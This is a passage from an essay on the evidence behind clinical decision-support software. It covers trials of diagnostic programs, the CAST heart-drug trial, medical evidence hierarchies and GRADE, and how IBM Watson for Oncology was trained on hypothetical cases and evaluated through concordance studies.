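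By the 1990s companies were selling programs of this kind, including QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. The programs' share of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%. Only 19% to 37% of the suggested diagnoses were relevant, and on average the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts considered reasonable. In *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, an editorial in the same issue, Kassirer (1994) gave the programs a grade of C.

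Each program also suggested, on average, about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant. Experts can therefore correct an oversight once somebody points it out, but they are much less likely to correct a belief they all hold.

### Trials with real patients

None of these tests could show whether patients do better when their doctors use such a program. That requires comparing patients whose doctors have it with patients whose doctors don't. Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, collected 100 controlled trials of this kind, 88 of them randomised. They counted a trial as showing an improvement only if at least half of the outcomes it measured got significantly better. The programs improved clinicians' performance in 62 of the 97 trials that measured it (64%),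 but improved patients' outcomes in only 7 of the 52 that measured them (13%). No trial showed a benefit for a major outcome such as death.

Diagnostic programs, the closest relatives of INTERNIST-1, did worst, improving performance in four of ten trials. Programs that reminded doctors about things like vaccinations and cancer screening improved it in 16 of 21. Programs succeeded in 74% of trials run by their own developers and in 28% of the others. Developers may install a program better and support it more enthusiastically, but they may also judge it more leniently or leave failures unpublished.

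These trials often measured performance by whether doctors did what guidelines recommend, such as examining the eyes and feet of patients with diabetes. The programs' knowledge usually came from guidelines or expert opinion too, so a doctor who followed a program's advice more often would score better whether or not the advice helped patients.

The pattern has continued with machine learning. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, October 2026) found only 11 studies that compared AI systems with usual care or older software in general practice. The systems improved workflow fairly consistently, for example in screening and referral, but benefits to patients were few and inconsistent. All 11 studies had a high risk of bias or worse. None reported how often clinicians overrode the AI, so it is hard to tell whether a disappointing result came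 from bad advice or from clinicians ignoring good advice. The search ended in June 2025, so the review does not cover the newest systems.

### Weak systems or small trials?

Small trials explain much of the gap that Garg and colleagues found. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of death from 10% to 8%, and a program raises the share of suitable patients who get it from 50% to 65%. Deaths among suitable patients then fall from 9.0% to 8.7%. A simple randomised trial needs about 330 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the change in treatment, and about 280,000 for the same chance of detecting the change in deaths. The median trial in the 2005 review had 488 patients, and only nine of the 100 trials reported calculating how many patients they would need to detect a change in a patient outcome.

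Real programs usually change practice by less than this. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites a 2020 analysis of 122 studies that found a 5.8% rise in the share of patients who received the desired care. In the 30 trials with clinical endpoints, a median of 3% more patients reached guideline targets. A program that changes so few decisions can't do much for patients as a group, however large the trial. Many of the systems were weak in this sense, even if their advice was good.

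Larger trials have found some benefits. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total. In eight, the systems improved some part of care, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse. In two, both of systems that predict which patients are in danger, they reduced deaths. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers 31 randomised trials with almost 1.7 million patients. AI improved the main outcome in 22 of them, though this outcome mostly measured care, not health. In pooled results, systems that interpret images reduced major cardiovascular events by about a quarter.

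*Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* (Hatton, Quarton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 hospital studies, four of them randomised, of software for MYCIN's task, choosing an antibiotic before the organism is known. Doctors who had the software followed guidelines more often. The odds of death were 24% lower, but the margin of error ran from 43% lower to 1% higher, and the evidence was of low quality. The best evidence was for a drop in the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria and encourage resistance when doctors overuse them. The software can therefore succeed without lowering the death rate, if patients do no worse on narrower drugs.

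Some of the advice may also have been wrong. Garg and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the lack of benefit to patients, but they did not check whether the programs' recommendations were sound. Checking would often be difficult, because publications on these systems frequently do not state the scientific basis of the advice (Aksu, Gashi and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*). If experts and guidelines recommend a harmful treatment, a program that gets more doctors to prescribe it will improve the doctors' measured performance but harm their patients.

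## The CAST heart-drug trial and medicine's ranking of evidence

In the 1980s many cardiologists recommended a treatment that turned out to be harmful. A heart attack leaves scarred muscle, and many survivors have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with these beats die at about four times the rate of other survivors. The beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping and the patient soon dies without an electric shock. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well, so they seemed likely to save lives.

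DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* points out that earlier trials of such drugs had found no drop in deaths. Doctors prescribed the two new drugs anyway, and by April 1989 more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of them, according to the manufacturers' estimate in Maloney's editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989).

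### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in June 1987 to enroll patients who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or moricizine, looking for a drug that suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. Of the 2,309 patients who had entered this stage by March 1989, 1,727 responded. The researchers then randomly assigned the responders to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo, so both groups contained only patients whose treatment had succeeded by the measure doctors were using.

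The investigators were confident enough to plan a one-sided statistical test, which can detect only a benefit. The independent board monitoring the data asked for a stricter standard of benefit and added a warning limit for harm.

| | On the drugs | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988, all three drugs: sudden deaths | 19 of 571 | 3 of 576 |
| Spring 1989, encainide and flecainide: deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
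| Spring 1989, encainide and flecainide: deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Final count, encainide and flecainide: deaths and cardiac arrests | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In September 1988 the board reviewed results for the two groups, labelled only X and Y. It thought 22 deaths were too few to act on and chose not to find out which group was which. By April 1989 the gap in deaths between the groups had passed the warning limit, and the board stopped both drugs when only about 15% of the expected deaths had been recorded. *Preliminary report* (1989) put the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 4.5.

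Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had taken it and its early results slightly favoured it. The researchers also changed the design so that some patients took a placebo during the first two weeks, instead of everyone taking a drug. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with three on placebo. The original design could not have shown this harm because it had no placebo group during that period.

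DeMets and Friedman conclude that extra beats were an invalid surrogate (medicine's word for a proxy outcome). Frequent extra beats predict death, but that does not mean removing them prevents it. They may mostly be a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could do harm of their own.

### Why nobody had noticed

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients over ten months. Doctors missed it, perhaps because they expected some of these patients to die suddenly anyway. The trial's planners expected 11% of untreated patients to die suddenly within three years, or roughly 3% in ten months. A cardiologist with 50 such patients on the drugs would have expected one or two arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests in that time and seen about two. The harm was obvious only in comparison with the placebo group, whose members did much better than the planners had assumed.

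The drug companies had larger collections of records, covering more than 3,000 patients, and also saw no sign of the danger, according to Pratt and Moyé (1990) in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*. A system trained on these real outcomes would probably have learned that the drugs were safe.

National death rates did not reveal the problem either. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, found that American deaths from coronary disease fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no temporary increase as sales rose and fell. They concluded that the drugs could not have caused 6,000 or more deaths a year, as a popular book had alleged. Fitting a straight line to ten yearly figures is a crude test. If all 200,000 users had been like CAST's patients, the drugs would have caused about 9,300 extra deaths in ten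 months. But the true toll was probably well below that, because many users had other rhythm disorders.

### What a system would have learned in 1988

Suppose a developer in 1988 had written a thousand cases about patients like those in CAST and asked cardiologists what to prescribe. In a survey taken before the trial's results, about half of the American cardiologists who replied said they gave antiarrhythmic drugs to such patients. The labels would have been split, and a majority vote could have turned a near-tie into a firm answer for or against the drugs.

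The system would also have learned to recommend drugs more confidently for patients with sicker hearts. Only 1% of the cardiologists treated extra beats in people with no symptoms and no heart disease, but 38% treated them in symptomless patients with coronary disease and a weakened left ventricle, and at least 80% did so in patients with both heart disease and symptoms. Other cardiologists asked to grade the system would have found this pattern sensible.

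Some of the system's advice would have been good, because the cardiologists' most common first choice was a beta blocker, an older kind of drug that does improve survival after a heart attack. But the cardiologists would in effect have taught the system to prescribe it to suppress extra beats, which is also a reason to prescribe flecainide. More labels from the same doctors would not have corrected that reasoning.

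Choosing different experts might have made a difference. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, summarises the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of the episode. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. Drug companies nevertheless supported the cardiologist who led a conference on how to test the drugs, and most of its speakers favoured counting extra beats over counting deaths. The companies then paid for seminars and distributed favourable studies. On this account, the apparent consensus came partly from marketing, and a developer who recruited well-known experts would have got cases influenced by that marketing.

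### The ladder of evidence

Medical researchers had already begun to rank evidence formally. In 1979 a Canadian task force on health check-ups put randomised trials at the top and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. Such a ranking is called an evidence hierarchy, and researchers have since proposed more than 80 of them. A typical one for treatments runs as follows:

1. Systematic reviews, which combine all the sound randomised trials of a treatment.
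2. Single randomised trials.
3. Cohort studies, which follow people who did and did not receive the treatment.
4. Case-control studies, which start from people who did and did not suffer an outcome and look back at their treatment.
5. Case series, which describe treated patients without a comparison group.
6. Expert opinion and reasoning from how the body works.

The companies' files on 3,000 patients probably belonged on the fifth rung, and the case for suppressing extra beats rested largely on the sixth.

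In 1992, the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group published the movement's manifesto, *Evidence-Based Medicine*. It describes a junior doctor whose patient has just had a first seizure. Under the old approach, a senior colleague tells her that the risk of another is high, and she tells the patient. Under the new one, she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a literature search and learns that the risk is 43% to 51% within a year, and below 20% once the patient has gone 18 months without a seizure. The group considered experience and biological reasoning necessary but not sufficient for making a decision.

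Many guideline panels now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which replaces the fixed ranking of study types with a starting rating that panels can adjust. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low because statistical adjustment may miss some confounding. Panels lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent or imprecise, if other studies probably went unpublished, or if the patients or outcomes studied differ somewhat from those the panel is considering. They can raise it for well-run non-randomised studies, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

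Ordinary records can give high certainty. Guyatt and colleagues cite a database of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 were in hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. These events rarely happen in a given month to people who haven't had a colonoscopy, so the study needed no control group. CAST did need one, because some heart attack survivors die suddenly with or without drugs.

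GRADE also separates certainty about an effect from the strength of a recommendation. According to *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention*, a 2026 guideline on aortic disease, a strong recommendation means that most patients would want the option, and a conditional one means that patients may reasonably choose differently. If trials proved that a chemotherapy drug adds six weeks of life and causes constant nausea, the right recommendation would still be conditional. In *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019) give chemotherapy with a small gain in survival as one example, and argue that every guideline needs consensus, however good its evidence.

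### Asking experts what they saw

Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, propose that guideline panels separate experts' evidence from their opinions. For example, a surgeon who reports operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is giving evidence, but the surgeon's conclusion that the operation works is an opinion, since the patients might have survived without it. They suggest collecting experts' observations on standard forms and rating them like a case series.

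The distinction would have been useful in the 1980s. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) surveyed 65 university cardiologists and found that 98% had seen antiarrhythmic drugs make a patient's arrhythmia worse. Asking them only what they would prescribe would have missed this. Their observations could not have shown how many patients died as a result, but they were a good reason to run a trial.

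In practice, observation and opinion are hard to separate. For a guideline on a rare clotting disorder, Schünemann and colleagues asked specialists how many patients they had seen and how large the effect of each treatment was. The number of patients is an observation, but the size of an effect is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which makes it an opinion by the researchers' own definition. Memory is also unreliable, as the Leeds team found when it asked clinicians how often symptoms occur.

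Many cardiology recommendations still rest on expert opinion, case studies or standard practice. Fanaroff and colleagues (2019) examined 2,930 recommendations in American heart guidelines and found that 8.5% were in the highest class of evidence, which requires more than one randomised trial or the equivalent, while 41.5% were in the lowest, which covers expert opinion, case studies and standard practice. In European guidelines, 54.8% of 3,399 recommendations were in the lowest class. The shares based on opinion alone may be lower, because the class includes some weak studies. Tricoci and colleagues (2009) had earlier found 11% of American recommendations in the highest class and 48% in the lowest, so the proportions changed little over a decade of trials.

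Guideline writers don't always explain what expert opinion is based on. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 69 guidelines from across medicine that used the term "expert opinion" and found it attached to 907 of their 2,390 recommendations. For 91% of those 907, the guideline gave no reason for using the label. A model trained on guidelines has little basis for distinguishing opinion-based recommendations from the others unless its developers keep the ratings attached.

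### What randomisation does and does not guarantee

Philosophers have questioned whether randomised trials should rank highest. John Worrall argued in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002) that randomisation does not guarantee balanced groups, because it balances them only on average over endless repetitions, and researchers run a trial once. Patients differ in countless ways, so the groups will almost certainly differ in some of them. With 20 unrelated characteristics, each with a 5% chance of a marked imbalance, the chance of at least one marked imbalance is 64%.

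The statistician Stephen Senn (2013) replied that a trial does not need balance in everything. Only the combined effect of all the imbalances on the outcome matters, and the margin of error already allows for that. If the drugs in CAST had no effect, chance imbalances would produce a gap as large as the final one about once in 10,000 trials. Senn's reply seems right for a trial of that size. But Worrall's point is a reason not to treat a small randomised trial as automatically better than a large, careful cohort study, and GRADE partly reflects this by lowering the rating of imprecise trials. Worrall also granted that randomisation stops doctors from choosing who gets the treatment.

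Nancy Cartwright raised a different problem in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007). A trial shows that a treatment worked in the people studied. Expecting it to work in other people requires reasons from outside the trial to think they are similar in the ways that matter.

*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) notes that most of CAST's patients had recently had a heart attack, and that only 19% had received angioplasty, which reopens blocked arteries, and another 19% bypass surgery. Guidelines nevertheless extended the trial's warning to related drugs and to other kinds of structural heart disease, such as thickened heart muscle. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) calls this a major error of interpretation. CAST's *Preliminary report* had cautioned that nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients.

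After a drug has more than doubled the death rate in one group, it is reasonable for guideline writers to demand evidence of safety before similar groups receive it. But researchers then left patients in those similar groups out of trials, so the evidence never came, and an assumption made for safety came to look like knowledge. Cartwright's objection applies at least as strongly to hospital records, since the Regensburg models lost accuracy in Düsseldorf.

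### Mechanisms and parachutes

Doctors usually need some idea of how a treatment works to judge whether a result will carry over. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson (2007) went further, arguing that a claim about cause and effect in medicine normally needs both evidence that the outcome changes with the treatment and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. On their view, an evidence hierarchy that ranks mechanisms lowest neglects one of the two kinds of evidence a causal claim normally needs.

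Jeremy Howick used CAST to argue the opposite. According to Leefmann, he held that reasoning from mechanisms can be fatal when the body's workings are complex and poorly understood, and that comparative trials often do better without it. Doctors have also accepted treatments long before anyone could explain them. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain.

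According to Holman's history, many experts at the time doubted the mechanism that CAST tested, so the trial is weaker evidence against relying on mechanisms in general. A fair review of the mechanisms would have included the drugs' known tendency to provoke arrhythmias as well as suppress them. Reviewers would then have known about two opposing effects, but only a count of deaths could settle which was larger. Mechanisms therefore seem most useful for deciding what to test and where a result applies, and much less reliable as a substitute for the test.

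Some treatments seem to need no trial. In 2003 Smith and Pell published a mock systematic review in the *BMJ* that searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one. Doctors have since cited the joke to defend untested treatments, and an IBM executive later made the same comparison for Watson for Oncology.

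The argument works for parachutes because the effect is enormous and immediate, and everyone knows what happens without one. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine already allows for such cases in its evidence hierarchy. It ranks a treatment near the top, even without a trial, if all patients died before the treatment existed and some now survive. Few treatments have effects this clear. Hayes and colleagues (2018) looked up 35 medical practices that authors had likened to parachutes. Researchers had tested most of them in trials, and only a minority of those tested had shown a clear benefit. In 1988, many doctors would have found it reasonable to liken the drugs in CAST to parachutes too.

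Yeh and colleagues (2018) then ran the trial. They randomised 23 people to wear a parachute or an empty backpack and jump an average of 0.6 metres from a parked aircraft, and found no difference in deaths or major injuries. Only people in no danger had agreed to take part. Cartwright's objection applies here because the result was accurate for the participants but useless for predicting what would happen to anyone jumping at altitude.

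### How often records agree with trials

Ranking trials above careful studies of records would matter less if the two usually agreed. In a Cochrane review, Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero (2014) pooled 14 earlier comparisons and found that the results of the two kinds of study differed by 8% on average, with a margin of error that included no difference.

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Cohort studies had suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had a third to a half fewer heart attacks. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of 16,608 women, found 29% more coronary disease among those given oestrogen with progestin. Women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with, though later analyses traced part of the disagreement to how long after menopause women started hormones and how the studies counted the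 first months of use.

The most systematic test is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) selected insured patients who would have qualified, compared those who had started each drug, and adjusted for recorded differences between the groups. Their results had a correlation of 0.82 with the trials' results and agreed with them on statistical significance in 24 of the 32 cases. They agreed in 15 of the 16 cases where claims data allowed a close imitation, and in nine of the other 16.

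This supports using outcome data, with some limits. The researchers split the imitations into close and loose ones after the main analysis. They also mostly compared patients on one drug with patients on another, which reduces confounding by indication because both groups were ill enough to need treatment. CAST would have been much harder to imitate because it compared drug treatment with a placebo, and insurance claims do not record how many extra beats a patient has per hour.

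Training a model directly on charts is also quite different from what RCT-DUPLICATE did. Wang and colleagues framed one question at a time, fixed the starting point for each patient and chose what to adjust for. A model trained to predict deaths from charts does none of this unless someone builds it in, so the project's success isn't evidence that such a model is reliable.

### What the hierarchy says about training data

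Medicine's hierarchy ranks the evidence for the claim behind a training label, and only when that claim is about what a treatment does. It doesn't place outcome records as a class above cases that experts invent. For example, a developer today could invent a heart attack survivor with frequent extra beats and attach the label "do not give flecainide", an answer that rests on a randomised trial, CAST. A real chart from 1988 in which the doctor prescribed flecainide would supply an answer that rests on expert opinion, which the hierarchy ranks lowest.

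Many labels make other kinds of claim. "This child has appendicitis" can be checked by a pathologist and doesn't need a randomised trial. "Tell the patient about both options" is partly a judgement about what patients are owed. Trials can show how patients respond to being told, but someone must first decide whether to count survival, comfort or the patient's own choice as success. GRADE leaves such decisions to the guideline panel. *Care for adults with COVID‐19*, a set of Australian guidelines that used GRADE, weighed resources, equity and acceptability alongside the certainty of the evidence.

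The hierarchy also does not rank ways of teaching a skill. *Evidence-Based Medicine* held that doctors learn how to question and examine patients from experienced colleagues, and that formal research could never supply this knowledge. It said trainees should watch exceptional clinicians at work. The group admitted that no long-term trial had shown that its own teaching method benefits patients, and that nobody was likely to run one. It relied on weaker evidence, such as a study in which graduates of its university knew more about treating high blood pressure than graduates of another school.

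Whether training on made-up cases produces better advice than training on charts is a question about the effect of an intervention. AI developers are well placed to answer it because they can train two copies of the same model, one on each kind of case, and compare them. That comparison would be a sounder guide than medicine's ranking of evidence, provided it includes patient outcomes and not only agreement with the experts who wrote the cases.

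## IBM Watson for Oncology

In 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a leading cancer hospital in New York, had the material for such a comparison. IBM's Watson computer system had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the year before, and MSK agreed to help turn it into an adviser on cancer treatment. MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* (2012) reported that MSK was providing 1.5 million patient case histories. But Watson for Oncology, the product IBM later sold, learned what to recommend largely from hypothetical patients, at most a few hundred for each type of cancer.

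Much of what outsiders know about the training comes from *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), an article by the health news outlet STAT. STAT's reporters had seen parts of two presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division.

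### How the doctors taught it

For each type of cancer, one or two MSK doctors made up patients with the help of IBM's engineers and decided how to treat them. By July 2017 they had produced between 106 cases (for ovarian cancer) and 635 (for lung cancer) for each of the eight cancers Norden listed. Watson marked recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advised against in red.

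Watson also searched journals and guidelines and displayed relevant studies beside its recommendations. But the recommendations came entirely from its training by MSK doctors, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an earlier STAT investigation republished by Scientific American. This could confuse users. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes saw Watson recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The study it displayed in support had tested the drug in patients whose cancer had spread there.

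STAT's reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer, where three MSK oncologists, specialising in surgery, radiation and drugs, met with five IBM engineers. They discussed what Watson should recommend when the cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. Watson could suggest removing the bladder, but the surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that this seldom cured such patients and that he had not seen it improve their survival. It could also suggest more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, objected that there was too little evidence to know which treatments belonged in green, the colour for recommended options. The doctors still worked through this and many other scenarios because the system needed answers.

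A colour records the doctors' answer but not how sure they were. Green could mean a treatment that several randomised trials support or one that three doctors settled on after a short discussion. A guideline panel using GRADE would have rated its certainty separately. Andrew Seidman, who led the session, called the hospital's influence on Watson "a very unapologetic bias" and considered the hospital's vast experience the next best thing to randomised trials. Medicine's evidence hierarchies rank it much lower. Still, doctors have to recommend something to patients whom no trial covers, and a specialist's guess is probably better than a generalist's.

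In later sessions the doctors reinforced Watson's training with records of real MSK patients. The labels were still the treatments the doctors preferred, and the training did not take into account whether the patients had lived or died.

### The internal findings

Norden told his colleagues that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". He noted that MSK's advice departed from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines, a standard American reference, and sometimes reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". A doctor at a Florida hospital that had bought the system told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases."

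He also criticised the number of training cases, which the developers had set "without statistical input". Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, so 635 cases cannot include one of each, and oncologists consider far more than ten facts. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) report in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* that Watson's breast cancer module had 270 patient attributes. A small set of cases can be enough if its writers concentrate on the points where the right treatment changes, such as the level of kidney function below which a drug becomes unsafe, but someone has to work out how many such points there are and check that the cases cover them.

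Norden's most alarming example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. MSK said it believed that the recommendation was part of IBM's system testing and that no real patient was given the advice. The documents contain no report of harm to any patient.

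Nobody has publicly explained how the error arose. One plausible reason is that few or none of the 635 hypothetical patients were bleeding, so Watson learned when bevacizumab is useful but not when to withhold it. The drug is a reasonable choice for some people with lung cancer. In the study by Suwanvecho and colleagues, a panel of oncologists in Thailand accepted a combination containing it for one patient but rejected the same combination for another, partly because of the risk of bleeding.

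### MSK's and IBM's defence

MSK told STAT that it had started with historical cases in 2014, while the product was still in development, and that IBM then found hypothetical cases more suitable because standards of care were changing too fast for old records to reflect them. Hypothetical cases also let the doctors include a range of treatments, whereas a patient's record contains only the treatment the patient received. MSK added that the cases were designed to represent groups of its real patients, that Watson provided safe options, and that treating doctors had to make the decisions. It said Norden's criticisms reflected "the robust nature of the process" of building the product. IBM said it had continually improved the system in response to customers and new evidence, with 11 software releases in the past year and national guidelines for cancers including colon and liver.

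Invented cases can cover a wider range of treatments than real charts, which is a good argument for using them. If a patient received drug A and lived for two years, her chart doesn't show how she would have done on drug B. A doctor who invents the same patient can mark A and B green, C orange and D red. These four labels are the doctor's opinions, but a chart could supply a label only for the drug she received.

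The argument about old records is also sound, but hypothetical cases go out of date too unless doctors relabel them, which they can do as soon as a trial's results come out. Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer, told STAT that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within a week of a conference presentation. Watson could not change that fast, because the team had to add new literature and cases. "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest," he said.

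MSK could have checked whether the hypothetical patients resembled real ones by comparing how often each feature appeared in the cases and in its records. Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, told STAT that he would want to see that kind of validation. Other experts thought hypothetical patients might train the system well if they were representative.

IBM's public descriptions of the training are harder to defend. In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said at a company event that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". The head of a New Jersey hospital group that used a version of the product believed it contained data on which colon cancer treatments had worked best around the world. Doctors may reasonably trust such a database more than the opinion of two colleagues in New York, so the misunderstanding could have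 affected how they used Watson's advice.

Training on outcomes would not have been easy either. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on a separate Watson adviser before shelving it amid internal allegations of overspending, delays and mismanagement. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that Watson had trouble with the abbreviations, shorthand and errors in medical records. Getting enough patients was an even bigger obstacle. She said that even 10,000 people with lung cancer was not a very big number. Dividing them by four stages, five genetic types, three age groups and two levels of general health leaves an average of 83 patients per group, or about 21 per treatment if doctors used four different treatments. Confounding by indication would also distort comparisons within these small groups.

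### Why the agreement studies could hardly fail

Most published research on Watson for Oncology consisted of concordance studies, which compared its advice with what oncologists chose for the same patients. In a test of 31 patients in Denmark, Watson and the oncologists agreed in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. Agreement was mostly much higher elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites about 80% for 590 patients with nine kinds of cancer in Thailand, and 96% for lung cancer in India.

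Norden wrote in a presentation that the studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". The published studies show several ways this happened.

Most researchers counted a case as agreement if the doctors chose any of Watson's green or orange treatments. If a patient has eight plausible treatments and Watson marks two green and three orange, a random choice among the eight would agree with Watson 63% of the time. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies, and the seven that gave a full breakdown covered 1,738 patients. The doctors' choice was green for 55% of these patients, orange for 29% and red for 10%, and Watson did not offer it for the other 6%. Agreement was therefore 84% if orange treatments are counted and 55% if they are not.

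Researchers could also have doctors review their disagreements with Watson a second time. Manipal Hospitals in India compared Watson's advice for 638 people with breast cancer with that of its tumour board, which The ASCO Post describes as a group of 12 to 15 oncologists who meet weekly to discuss patients. Fierce Biotech noted that the first report gave 90% agreement overall but only 45% for cancers that had spread. For the later published version, doctors reviewed the cases in which they had disagreed with Watson, again without seeing its advice. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, report that this raised agreement from 77% to 93%. The second review was reasonable because treatments had changed in the meantime. But the doctors might also have changed their minds about some cases in which they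 had agreed with Watson, and reviewing only the disagreements could raise the score but not lower it.

Studies of Watson usually excluded patients it could not handle when they calculated agreement. Tian and colleagues studied stomach cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China, and left out 63 patients who were outside Watson's scope. Agreement was 54.5% among the 235 patients who remained after these and other exclusions. Counting the 63 as disagreements would have lowered it to 43%.

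Even a fair score would be hard to interpret, because it would mostly measure how closely local practice resembles MSK's. The Danish oncologists thought Watson gave too much weight to American studies. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. In Qingdao, 55 patients received SOX, a combination of two chemotherapy drugs that is common in East Asia but was not among Watson's options. Adding SOX would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9% without making Watson any better at judging patients.

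Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, point out that high agreement with doctors can show at most that a system is as good as they are. A better system must sometimes disagree with them. High agreement may still be useful, they argue, if the aim is to save specialists' time. But when the system and the doctors make the same mistake, it counts as agreement, as it would have for MYCIN.

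Doctors without specialists to consult had the most to gain from Watson, but their agreement with it was even weaker evidence that its advice was good. At a hospital in Mongolia with no oncologists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. They may well have given better care as a result, but they were also the least likely to notice an unsafe recommendation, such as bevacizumab for a patient who was bleeding.

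### Asking who was right

According to the Manipal study, no "gold standard" existed beyond expert opinion. This is nearly true for an individual patient, because nobody can observe how the same person would have done on a different treatment. But researchers can still compare groups of patients or ask independent experts to judge the disagreements.

In an IBM-funded study, Suwanvecho and colleagues compared Watson's advice with the treatment that doctors had given at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. When the two differed, a panel of four of the hospital's oncologists rated both without knowing which was which.

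| Verdict | Treatment pairs, out of 313 |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, not sent to the panel | 166 |
| Different, both acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the hospital doctors' unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

Measured by agreement alone, Watson would have scored 53%. In the 147 pairs that differed, the panel accepted the doctors' treatment 100 times and Watson's 72 times. Watson therefore did worse than the doctors, but in 19 pairs its suggestion was acceptable and theirs was not. It could have been somewhat useful as a second opinion, provided doctors could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

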